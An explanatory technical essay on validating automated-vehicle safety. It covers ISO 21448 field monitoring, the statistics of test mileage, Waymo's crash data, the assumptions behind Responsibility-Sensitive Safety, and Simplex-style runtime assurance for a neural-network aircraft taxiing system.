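The developers can point to a test and a remedy for a known scenario such as low sun, but for the unknown scenarios in area 3 they can only argue that hazardous behaviour from unidentified causes will be rare enough. That argument may be sound, but it rests on a limited sample of driving and on the assumptions that this sample represents what customers will meet and that the roads will stay much as they are.

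*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) objects to relying on the SOTIF process alone, because more testing helps less when the remaining problems are numerous and individually rare. If triggering events have a heavy-tailed distribution, it might be too expensive to find enough of them before release to be confident that the risk is acceptable, even if the system passes every test of the known hazards.

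Suppose, for example, that 10,000 different triggering conditions remain, and each causes hazardous behaviour once in 10 billion kilometres. Together they cause it once in a million kilometres. A test fleet that covers 10 million kilometres will encounter about ten of them, and fixing all ten reduces the risk by only 0.1%. If a single triggering condition caused all of this hazardous behaviour, the same fleet would encounter it about ten times, and one successful fix would eliminate the risk.

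After release, 100,000 customers who each use the pilot for 10,000 kilometres a year would drive a billion kilometres a year in total. They would experience about 1,000 cases of hazardous behaviour, from roughly 950 different triggering conditions. More than 90 percent of the conditions would still be undiscovered. But 1,000 cases are enough to measure the overall rate to within a few percent, while ten cases leave it uncertain by about a third. Operation is therefore much more useful for checking the estimated rate than for completing the list of triggering conditions, provided that the company learns of the cases.

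Of the reasons for monitoring, the need to check the pre-release risk estimate follows most directly from the standard's logic. Testing before release produces an estimate of the risk from unknown scenarios, and the company releases the system based on that estimate. Only use on the road can show whether the estimate was right. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives checking the estimate's accuracy as an example of what field monitoring under the standard includes.

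### What clause 13 adds

ISO added clause 13, on the operation phase, in the 2022 edition. The main text of the specification this edition replaced, ISO (2019), ended with clause 12, on the criteria for release. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* says the 2019 text has a section on field monitoring, but the 2019 table of contents lists no clause on the subject. The 2022 edition also extended the scope to all levels of driving automation. The 2019 text covered Levels 1 and 2, where a human driver constantly supervises the car and can correct many mistakes. ISO does not link the two changes, but they fit together because an estimate of residual risk matters more when nobody is supervising.

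The company has to define its field monitoring process before release. According to a summary by Reichenbächer and colleagues, it may have to reconsider the risk if someone discovers a hazard, functional insufficiency or triggering condition that the analysis missed, or if an assumption stops being true, for instance because traffic regulations or the surroundings change. For example, if a highway authority began using a new kind of reflective lane marking, the pilot's low-sun tests might no longer apply.

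For higher levels of automation, a company may need data recorders in the cars. These can capture emergency reactions by the system, unexpected takeovers by the driver, and situations that end in a minimal risk condition. All three are useful, but they depend on the system or the driver noticing that something is wrong. A pilot that follows a sealed crack towards the edge of its lane without detecting the error may trigger no emergency reaction, and a user who is reading may not take over. If the car then drifts back, recordings of these three kinds of event will not include the near miss. Complaints, accident reports and comparisons with map data could reveal some of the missed cases.

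A count of incidents, such as ten lane departures in low sun, also means little unless the company knows how many kilometres its cars drove in those conditions. Reichenbächer and colleagues, some of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that only customers' own cars can supply representative figures. Storage, transmission capacity and privacy limit what those cars can send, so the researchers propose compressing each drive. Software would label what every nearby vehicle does, such as changing lanes or slowing down, and describe each movement with an equation, for instance a polynomial with six coefficients. Engineers could then reconstruct the scene and estimate how common each scenario is. The project is at an early stage, and the researchers have not yet decided which equations suit which manoeuvres or how to represent the statistical links between them.

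BMW monitors its Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, while customers use it. Werling and colleagues describe a dedicated team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre across the customer fleet, meaning every time a car brings itself to a safe state. BMW has criteria for when it must shut the system down in an area because incidents have clustered there unexpectedly. The researchers report that the system is operating within expected norms, but they publish no figures. They also say that automated cars might themselves change the traffic around them, so that scenarios occur more or less often than the developers assumed.

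Clause 13 also includes a process for evaluating and resolving the issues that monitoring uncovers. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe the findings as feeding back into the rest of the SOTIF process. Suppose monitoring like BMW's showed a cluster of lane departures on one stretch of road shortly after sunrise. The company would first establish whether the cause was already known and whether the rate exceeded its estimate. It could then block the pilot on that road at that hour, a restriction of the kind clause 8 covers, while engineers looked for the triggering condition. A change to the lane detector would have to go through the tests and the release decision again.

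### Monitoring a fleet and monitoring a car

Field monitoring is easy to confuse with a runtime monitor, especially since both may use equipment in the car. After a detection, a runtime monitor triggers a response on the same trip, while field monitoring leads people to revise the risk estimate, the design or the conditions of use, usually for later trips.

Under clause 8 of the standard, engineers can add a runtime monitor as a modification of the system or as part of a restriction or a handover. Becker and colleagues suggest one for crosswinds and black ice, which a camera may be unable to see. The software would compare the planned path with the car's actual path, and a growing difference would indicate that something was pushing the car aside. For low sun, a monitor could measure how much of the camera image is overexposed and prompt the user to take over above a certain level. Engineers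 would test this monitor under clauses 9 to 11 like any other part of the car. Once the car is in use, field monitoring would show whether the monitor misses dangerous glare or interrupts too many trips for no reason.

Some researchers want cars to detect unknown scenarios as they occur. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) describes a monitor that learns how objects normally move and flags anything missing from or poorly represented in its training data. The paper equates these cases with areas 3 and 4, but they match only approximately. In the standard, "unknown" means unknown to the developers, who may know of a scenario that is rare in their data. Much of what such a monitor flags would also be harmless, because area 4 contains unusual scenarios that the car handles well. An alarm therefore shows only that a scenario is unfamiliar,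 and a separate method is needed to judge whether it is dangerous.

### Missing numbers and the first car

Burton and McDermid criticise the standard for giving no guidance on how to set quantitative criteria for judging whether few enough unknown triggering conditions remain. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of ways to generate test scenarios, similarly notes that the standard sets no threshold for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk.

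The standard does contain ways to arrive at a number. Betschinske and colleagues list several of its principles, including reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, being at least as good as comparable existing systems, and achieving a positive risk balance, in which the system prevents more harm than it causes. Another principle, minimum endogenous mortality, compares the added risk with the natural death rate of the healthiest age group. Werling and colleagues calculate that one version of this principle allows $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ deaths per hour for a car used 400 hours a year. For emergency braking, an annex uses the distance people drive between rear-end collisions as the benchmark for unneeded braking.

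ISO also has a reason not to prescribe one figure. It defines unreasonable risk by what society judges unacceptable in a certain context, and societies and markets differ. Still, a manufacturer can choose among the principles or use others, so two companies could follow the standard and accept quite different risks. Burton and McDermid's objection still holds to that extent. The problem also affects field monitoring, because a company needs a figure before it can tell whether the rate on the road is too high.

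Werling and colleagues make a related complaint that the standard is vague about how developers of Level 3 systems and above should carry out its suggestion to break down a criterion for the whole vehicle into performance figures for its components. BMW's framework does this with statistical models. In a simplified example, a car has three sensors and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. If they fail independently, the combined system has an estimated failure probability of about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate. An unknown triggering condition that impairs two sensors at once would invalidate this reduction in testing, so independence is another assumption for a company to check in operation.

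Burton and McDermid's second criticism is that the standard does not address a system's resilience to unknown triggering conditions. It requires an argument that dangerous surprises are rare, but rare surprises still occur, and field monitoring can protect only the cars that come after the first one affected. The standard's definition of a fallback partly answers this criticism, because it covers responses to a detected functional insufficiency as well as to a fault. But the car must first detect the insufficiency, which is least likely when nobody foresaw it. The criticism therefore seems right, and a company that wants resilience has to add it by other means, such as lower speeds, larger safety margins or monitors that do not share the main system's assumptions.

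They also describe the standard as limited to technical performance, which is somewhat too strong. Its scope includes foreseeable misuse, remote assistance and communication with a back office that can affect a vehicle's decisions. A SOTIF analysis could properly cover Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests during the San Francisco blackout, though Arizona's failure to review Uber's tests would fit less easily.

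### Newer documents and the second edition

ISO has since published two related specifications. One of them, ISO/PAS 8800 from 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. Werling and colleagues observe that it shifts the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and tools. This affects how a company responds to problems found in operation. If a learned lane detector fails in low sun, the cause may be a lack of low-sun images in the training data, in which case the company collects them, retrains the detector and tests it again. But the document assumes that developers have already broken down the vehicle's risk criterion into targets for the AI component, so it does not resolve Werling and colleagues' complaint about ISO 21448.

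ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers automated driving systems. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft suggesting that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems. They add that the distances would not be feasible if developers calculated the requirement for higher levels in the same way as for Level 2. Accepting the smaller amount of test driving would leave more uncertainty at release for field monitoring to resolve.

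A second edition of ISO 21448 is at an early stage. The revision project began on 14 October 2025, according to the German standards body DIN (*Road vehicles*), and study of a working draft started on 3 July 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (*Road vehicles*). The scope in the Serbian listing is the same as in the 2022 edition, including the activities during operation.

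## Evidence before release: test mileage and proved driving rules

ISO 21448 requires developers to show before release that the risk from unidentified scenarios is acceptably low. Two strong ways to attempt this are to drive a car so far without harm that a dangerous car would almost certainly have hurt someone, or to prove mathematically that a car following certain rules will not cause a collision. Both results depend on conditions that can stop holding once the car is in use.

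### How far a car has to drive without a death

Suppose that a car causes harmful events at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and that one event does not make the next more or less likely. The number of events in $n$ miles then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of no event at all is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Testers want this chance to be small, so that a car with a rate of $\lambda$ or worse would rarely get through the test by luck. If they accept a chance of at most $1-C$, where $C$ is the confidence level, then $e^{-\lambda n} = 1-C$, and taking logarithms gives the distance they need:

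$$n = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{\lambda}$$

At 95 percent confidence the numerator is about 3.0, so the test must be about three times as long as the average distance between events at the rate in question. Betschinske and colleagues found the same formula in an annex of ISO 21448, where it is used to convert an acceptance criterion into a test distance.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so $\lambda$ is $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ and $n$ is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time of the study, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years.

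The formula works for hours as well. Burton and McDermid cite a target of one hazardous event in ten million hours. Supporting a claim that a system meets this target would take about 30 million hours without an event, or 34 years of nonstop driving by 100 cars. A driver-assistance system needs far less test driving. Werling and colleagues suggest that one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours might be acceptable if a driver is there to correct it, and 3,000 hours without a failure would support a claim that the system meets that rate. They call it the "approval trap" when a company builds a car without a human fallback and only then tries to establish its failure rate by driving.

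The confidence level limits how often a car worse than the target would pass by luck, but it is not the probability that a car that has passed is safe. Many cars safer than human drivers would also fail. A car that causes half as many deaths as human drivers has only a 22 percent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe as human drivers has a 74 percent chance. After a death, the developers can't keep driving until the average looks better, because every extension gives a car worse than the target another chance to pass. If they want to allow one death, they have to decide so in advance, and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

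Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure a rate, or to show that it is lower than the human rate. All figures in this table are for 95 percent confidence.

| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
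| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A company could drive a few million test miles before release, enough to learn something about crashes and injuries. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot supply the evidence about deaths in time. They treat the human death rate as known and fixed, which makes their figures somewhat optimistic. But the rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

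### New software and new streets

The formula assumes a constant rate, which requires the same car on the same kind of road. Developers change the software throughout testing, often because a test has revealed a fault. The repair probably makes the car safer, but a different system drove the earlier miles, so strictly the mileage count should restart at zero after each change.

Few engineers would discard all those miles after an update, since most of the car's behaviour usually stays the same. Bayesian statistics can formally include the old evidence as a starting belief, which new data then corrects. Betschinske and colleagues point out that there is no standardised method for choosing that starting belief, and that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly. Engineers must therefore judge how much weight to give the old miles, and their judgment can affect the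 result more than the new data does.

Where the test miles were driven matters just as much. According to Waymo's published benchmarks, human drivers on the kinds of streets where it operates have about 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, with each neighbourhood weighted by how much Waymo drives there. A clean record in Phoenix would therefore be weak evidence of safety in San Francisco, even with identical software. A record also becomes weaker evidence over time, as road layouts, traffic laws and other people's driving change.

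### Why fixing faults may not help much

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, compares two cars in his slides for a NASA workshop on autonomy (Koopman, 2018). Each car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, so each meets about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles of testing.

If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, the test fleet encounters each kind about ten times, and the engineers may be able to fix them all. If there are 100,000 equally common kinds, the fleet encounters only about 1 percent of them, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

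In a heavy-tailed distribution, very many rare kinds of event together make up a large share of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that such a distribution could make it ineffective for developers to drive, wait for a failure and fix it. The "ceiling" is the level of safety at which repeating this process stops helping. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) extends the point to safety standards, arguing that they concentrate on reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards and still carry assumptions from cars with a human supervisor.

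If a car's failures have a heavy tail, meaning that many of them come from situations that are each very rare, a company could measure quite precisely that the car is not safe enough and still have no efficient way to improve it one fault at a time. It would do better to look for what many of these situations have in common and respond to that, for instance by making the car slow down whenever its sensors disagree.

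Only data can show whether road surprises have a heavy tail, and Koopman's slides put a question mark after the term. A company can check roughly from its own records. It can use a method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind as the share of past surprises whose kind has appeared only once. After a billion miles, this share would be close to zero for the car with 100 kinds of surprise and about 99 percent for the car with 100,000. The weakness of this check is that its result depends on which surprises engineers count as the same kind.

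Rare events are also a problem for learned software. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A modest sample of tickets will contain small prizes but almost certainly no jackpot, although the jackpot is in some sense the most important outcome. Data from ordinary driving similarly lacks the severe crashes a car most needs to learn from.

### Ways to shorten the road test

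If nobody can drive far enough, developers can try to learn more from each mile. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches to doing this, using automatic emergency braking as their example. The approaches differ mainly in what a developer has to assume to need fewer miles.

One approach is to count something more frequent than harm. Unneeded braking injures people only if another car is close behind and its driver cannot respond in time. If $A_H$ is the acceptable rate of harm, the acceptable rate of unneeded braking is

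$$R_{HB} = \frac{A_H}{P(S|C)\,P(C|E)\,P(E|HB)}$$

where the terms below the line are the probability of exposure to a dangerous situation when the braking occurs, the probability that nobody can then control it, and the probability that the result is severe enough to count. Suppose a car is close behind in one case out of ten, its driver fails to avoid a collision in one of five such cases, and every collision counts. The acceptable rate of unneeded braking is then 50 times the acceptable rate of collisions, and the required test distance is 50 times shorter. The saving is only as good as the two probabilities. If the system tends to brake without reason in dense traffic, one in ten is too low, and the car passes a test that it should fail.

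Developers can also split the unwanted behaviour into steps. Emergency braking activates wrongly only after the software has wrongly predicted a collision, and such predictions may be much more common than the braking. Developers can count these predictions on the road and separately estimate how often one leads to braking, using recordings from earlier cars. This works only if the software makes the same mistakes on the old recordings as it would in new driving, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to correct the figures if it does not.

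Simulation promises the largest savings. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) treats safety as a number $f(X)$ that a simulator computes for each traffic situation $X$, for example the smallest distance between the car and anything else. Given a distribution $P_0$ of how traffic normally behaves, the aim is to estimate the probability that this number falls to a dangerous level $\gamma$ or below:

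$$p_\gamma = P_0\big(f(X) \le \gamma\big)$$

Drawing situations at random from $P_0$ would waste nearly all the computing time on uneventful driving. In importance sampling, engineers instead draw situations from another distribution $Q$, in which dangerous ones are common, and correct for this by multiplying each result by $P_0(X)/Q(X)$. Suppose the car crashes only when someone cuts in extremely close, which happens in one encounter in a million. Estimating that probability to within about 10 percent takes around 100 million runs drawn from $P_0$. If the engineers make the cut-in happen in one run out of a hundred and give each crash a weight of 1/10,000, about 10,000 runs are enough.

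This calculation assumes that $P_0$ is accurate. If close cut-ins are ten times as common as the traffic model implies, the estimated risk will be ten times too low however many runs the engineers add. A situation that is missing from the model, such as a highway patrol traffic break, never occurs in the simulation. The simulated sensors must also fail as real ones do, and low sun on wet asphalt is harder to reproduce than the position of a car. Simulation is therefore very good for working out the consequences of what developers know about traffic, but they still need to observe real traffic.

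Betschinske and colleagues also conclude that every approach has gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace driving on real roads. Combining several would still be worthwhile. If one cut the required test mileage by a factor of 50 and another by a factor of ten, some of the targets for driver assistance would become achievable. For the target on deaths caused by a driverless car, developers would be relying on several assumptions combined.

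### What 271 million driverless miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's first case requires. Waymo reports that, excluding freeways, its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers in the same cities, and 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury. The 95 percent figure corresponds to about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Such a small count could be misleading by chance, but the true reduction is probably not much below 85 percent.

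Waymo chose the method and published the result itself, so an outside check is valuable. For the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the reports that companies must file with the federal regulator on crashes of automated cars. They counted only crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, because companies report scrapes that human drivers do not. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 75). For injury crashes the reduction was 81 percent, close to Waymo's own figure.

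The researchers' judgments about the reports were subjective, and the results vary by place. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco, and the Austin sample was too small to be informative. About half the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. Only three crashes involved cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo's rate was better or worse than that of human drivers. Still, two different methods produced results in the same direction, and the difference is too large for these weaknesses to explain.

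Too few miles have been driven to compare fatal crash rates with those of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports. By the failure-free formula, 50 million miles without a fatal crash rule out only rates above about 6 per 100 million miles, while human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's total mileage is larger, but the company states that it is not yet enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it does not report them as a separate category.

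Waymo also pools all its software versions since it began driverless service because, as it correctly explains, splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. The 95 percent figure is therefore an average over those versions, and the latest one could be better or worse. The figure also excludes freeways, where Waymo's construction-zone incidents happened. And a crash rate doesn't count cases where a car blocks a fire truck without touching anything.

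No test programme before release could have produced these figures. When an employee is at the wheel, the company has to guess what the car would have done if the employee had not intervened, and testing could not cover that many miles anyway. Waymo presents the data as a check after release and says that it bases its decisions to release software on a safety case.

The evidence also covers only one company. Other companies are not required to publish their mileage, and most do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says current data collection is not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

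### A following distance with a proof

A mathematical proof does not depend on test mileage because it covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has encountered. However, it is hard to decide what to prove. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether the car's action is correct depends on who else is nearby and what the specification forbids. The paper concludes that verifying the correctness of a whole driving system is infeasible.

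Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to support a narrower claim, that a car obeying its rules should never cause a collision, though another driver may still hit it. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed it in 2017. They translated common-sense duties, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, into inequalities about speed and distance.

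The simplest rule concerns following another car. It asks what gap is large enough if the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. In the worst case, the following car is accelerating at that moment and continues to do so until it responds. Only then does it brake, perhaps gently. The minimum gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

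or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the greatest acceleration of the rear car during that time, $b$ is the least braking it commits to afterwards, and $B$ is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car travels before it stops.

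Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² for the rear car and at most 8 m/s² for the front car:

$$15 + 0.25 + \frac{31^2}{8} - \frac{30^2}{16} \approx 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 - 56.3 \approx 79\ \text{m}$$

The proof goes step by step through time. While the gap is larger than $d_{\min}$, the car may drive without restriction. When the gap shrinks to $d_{\min}$, the car must respond within $\rho$ and then brake at $b$ or harder until the gap is safe again. The formula already allows for the hardest braking by the front car, so even in the worst case the rear car stops behind it. A safe situation therefore always leads to another safe one, however long the car drives.

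### Where the proof stops

Now suppose that it has rained and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s². The front car might have better tyres or be on a drier patch, so its figure stays at 8. The third term of the formula grows to about 160 m, and the minimum gap becomes about 119 m. If the rear car doesn't detect the change and keeps its 79 m gap, it can hit the stationary car in front at about 15.5 m/s, or 56 km/h. This can happen even though the rear car follows its rule exactly, because the theorem, while still true, assumes harder braking than the car can achieve on this road.

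Each of the other assumptions can fail in a similar way. The table starts from the 79 m example and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Gap then needed | Possible check during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear car can brake at 4 m/s² | Wet road allows only 3 m/s² | 119 m | Estimate grip from wheel slip and rain sensors |
| Rear car responds within 0.5 s | Slow detection or an overloaded computer takes 1.5 s | 127 m | Time each step of the software |
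| Front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | It hits a stationary truck and stops almost instantly | 135 m | Watch the traffic beyond it; collect fleet data on hard stops |
| The measured gap is correct | The sensor reads 10 m too far | A reading of 89 m | Compare several sensors |

The formula leaves some margin. On a dry road, a car that kept a distance of 79 m and then braked at 8 m/s² instead of 4 would just avoid hitting the car that had struck the truck. RSS does not guarantee this result, which depends on the particular numbers in this example.

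Engineers also have to trade traffic flow against safety when they choose the values in the rule. At 79 m, other drivers will keep moving into the gap, and the car will have to drop back each time. If the engineers assumed that the car could always brake at 8 m/s², the minimum gap would shrink to 19 m. Traffic would flow better and the proof would still be mathematically valid, but the assumption would be false on a wet road. Because a company can claim a proved following distance and still be taking a large risk, the assumed values deserve as much scrutiny as the theorem.

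Accurate perception is the hardest assumption to guarantee. The rule takes the position and speed of the car ahead as given. In Tempe, Uber's software failed to predict the pedestrian's path, and a proved rule would have relied on the same faulty description. Developers have to gather data to find out how often perception fails badly enough to violate the proof's assumptions, and the mileage formula applies to those failures.

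RSS is still more useful than a mileage total for planning measures in operation, because its formula contains the quantities that a runtime monitor has to track. A clean test record does not show which changes would make it invalid. If a monitor detects reduced grip, the car can put the lower value of $b$ into the formula and drop back to a gap of 119 m, which the proof also covers. The safety argument then depends partly on the monitor, so developers need evidence that it works.

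### The cost of waiting

Since neither method can establish before release that a system is safe, somebody has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Waiting for better evidence also does harm if human drivers kill people in the meantime. *The Enemy of Good*, a later RAND study, compared projected deaths if driverless cars are introduced when they are only slightly safer than human drivers with projected deaths if society waits for much safer ones. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long term under any of the conditions it explored. At best the numbers were comparable, and in some cases waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

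Part of the reason is that the cars improve through use. Waiting did about as well as early release only if the cars could become much safer quickly without widespread deployment, which is implausible according to the study. The study's conclusion also depends on the cars being safer than human drivers when they are released. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would have to drive 215 billion miles to show a 5 percent improvement in the death rate. The policy of releasing a slightly safer car therefore relies on knowledge that nobody can have at the time. A company that believes its car is 5 percent safer than human drivers could easily be releasing one that is more dangerous than they are.

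Another objection concerns who bears the risk. A passenger chooses to ride in a driverless car and the company collects the fares, but a nearby pedestrian or cyclist has not agreed to the risk. Total deaths could also fall while deaths in one of these groups rise. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman responds to claims of a moral imperative to deploy by arguing that lower net harm is only a starting point for calling a car safe enough.

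Early release can lead to more deaths even by RAND's own reasoning. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), RAND warns that the backlash after a crash by an immature car could stop the whole industry. Teoh and colleagues note that single crashes helped end the programmes at Uber and at Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors.

The usual answer to both sides is staged deployment, in which a company starts with a few cars in an easy area and expands only while the results stay good. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies of this kind, with liability shared among developers, insurers, government and consumers, and regulations that authorities plan from the start to revise as evidence comes in. Waymo grew roughly this way, and its driverless mileage in Phoenix rose from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024.

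By the failure-free formula, after $N$ miles without an event, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the event rate is below about $3/N$ per mile. Over the next $N$ miles, a car at that limit would cause about three events on average. Doubling the mileage at each stage therefore keeps the plausible harm per stage roughly constant while the evidence improves, provided that someone counts the events and has the power to halt the expansion. The public still bears some of the test risk, but much less than if the company had released the whole fleet at once.

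This reasoning fails if the next stage differs in kind from the last. Moving from Phoenix to San Francisco, or from city streets to freeways, changes the rate that the earlier miles measured. Fleet growth can also change it, even within one city. Help requests from a dozen cars at dark traffic signals would probably not have overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff, so a small pilot in San Francisco could have run for years without revealing the problem that stalled the fleet in December 2025.

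## A runtime monitor and fallback for an aircraft taxiing by neural network

The proof behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety takes perception as given, but many autonomous systems perceive through neural networks, which are very hard to verify. Runtime assurance lets engineers use such a network anyway by surrounding it with simpler components that they can verify and that take over when the system gets close to danger. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) describes Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that combines proofs at design time with monitoring in operation. In a well-documented example from the programme's first phase, a team led by the avionics maker Collins Aerospace built a monitor and fallback for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway by camera.

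### A network that loses the centreline

Boeing supplied the taxiing system. A camera on the right wing films the runway ahead, and a neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline (cross-track error) and the angle between its direction and the runway's (heading error). A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands. Published descriptions of the network differ, probably because the teams used different versions. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports 24 layers, while *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) reports about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

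The usual way of assuring aircraft software does not work for the neural network. Under the aviation standard DO-178C, developers must show that software does what its requirements state and nothing else, by tracing the code back to requirements and measuring how much of it their tests exercise. Cofer points out in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that a few tests can exercise all of a neural network's code without revealing unintended behaviour, and that no single weight or line of code corresponds to a requirement.

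In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested Boeing's system without a monitor. They ran more than 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each, varying the time of day, the clouds, the rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading, which could be up to 8 metres and 30 degrees off the centreline. The aircraft had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then had to stay there. It did so in 55.2 percent of the runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1 percent.

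The researchers found several causes of the failures. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning and at a point where a crossing runway interrupted the markings. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image and made the network's estimates less accurate. When the researchers gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, every run that had failed succeeded, so the network's errors had caused all the failures.

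Retraining on more varied images helped a lot. The best version met the requirement in 86 percent of runs and left the runway in 0.5 percent. But one attempt to improve performance at the crossing, by adding more images of it to the training data, lowered the success rate from 82 to 73 percent. Fremont and colleagues call the remaining failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though Boeing built this one only as a prototype.

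### The Simplex pattern

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published the general solution in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains it with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they can. They let the fast program rearrange the list but prevent it from adding, deleting or altering items. A simple check then shows whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if the fast program has mistakes.

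A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right command. Sha's Simplex architecture therefore checks the command's consequences. It pairs a complex controller that nobody fully trusts with a simple fallback that engineers have verified, and it carries out the complex controller's command only if the fallback could still recover from the resulting state. The switch to the fallback must happen while recovery is still possible.

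Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

The industry standard for this approach in aviation is ASTM F3269. According to NASA, it grew out of the agency's work on drones with several monitors, after the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took an interest. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), guides developers on what evidence to offer an aviation authority about a drone with complex functions. Collins based its demonstrator on this edition. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft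 Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems generally and describes runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for a complex function.

Engineers who use a runtime monitor still have to verify parts of the system before release. According to ASTM, the standard's scope requires runtime assurance components to meet whatever level of design assurance a safety assessment sets. Engineers move the hardest verification work from the network to components small enough to verify.

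### Four monitors and three commands

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes four monitors in the taxiing demonstrator, three of which estimate the cross-track error without the neural network.

| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the velocity that GPS measures to track the aircraft's position | Preferred |
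| Computer vision | Finds the centreline in the image by conventional edge and pattern detection | GPS is unavailable or has the larger error |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | Neither of the other two is available |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the network's training data | To allow recovery after an intervention |

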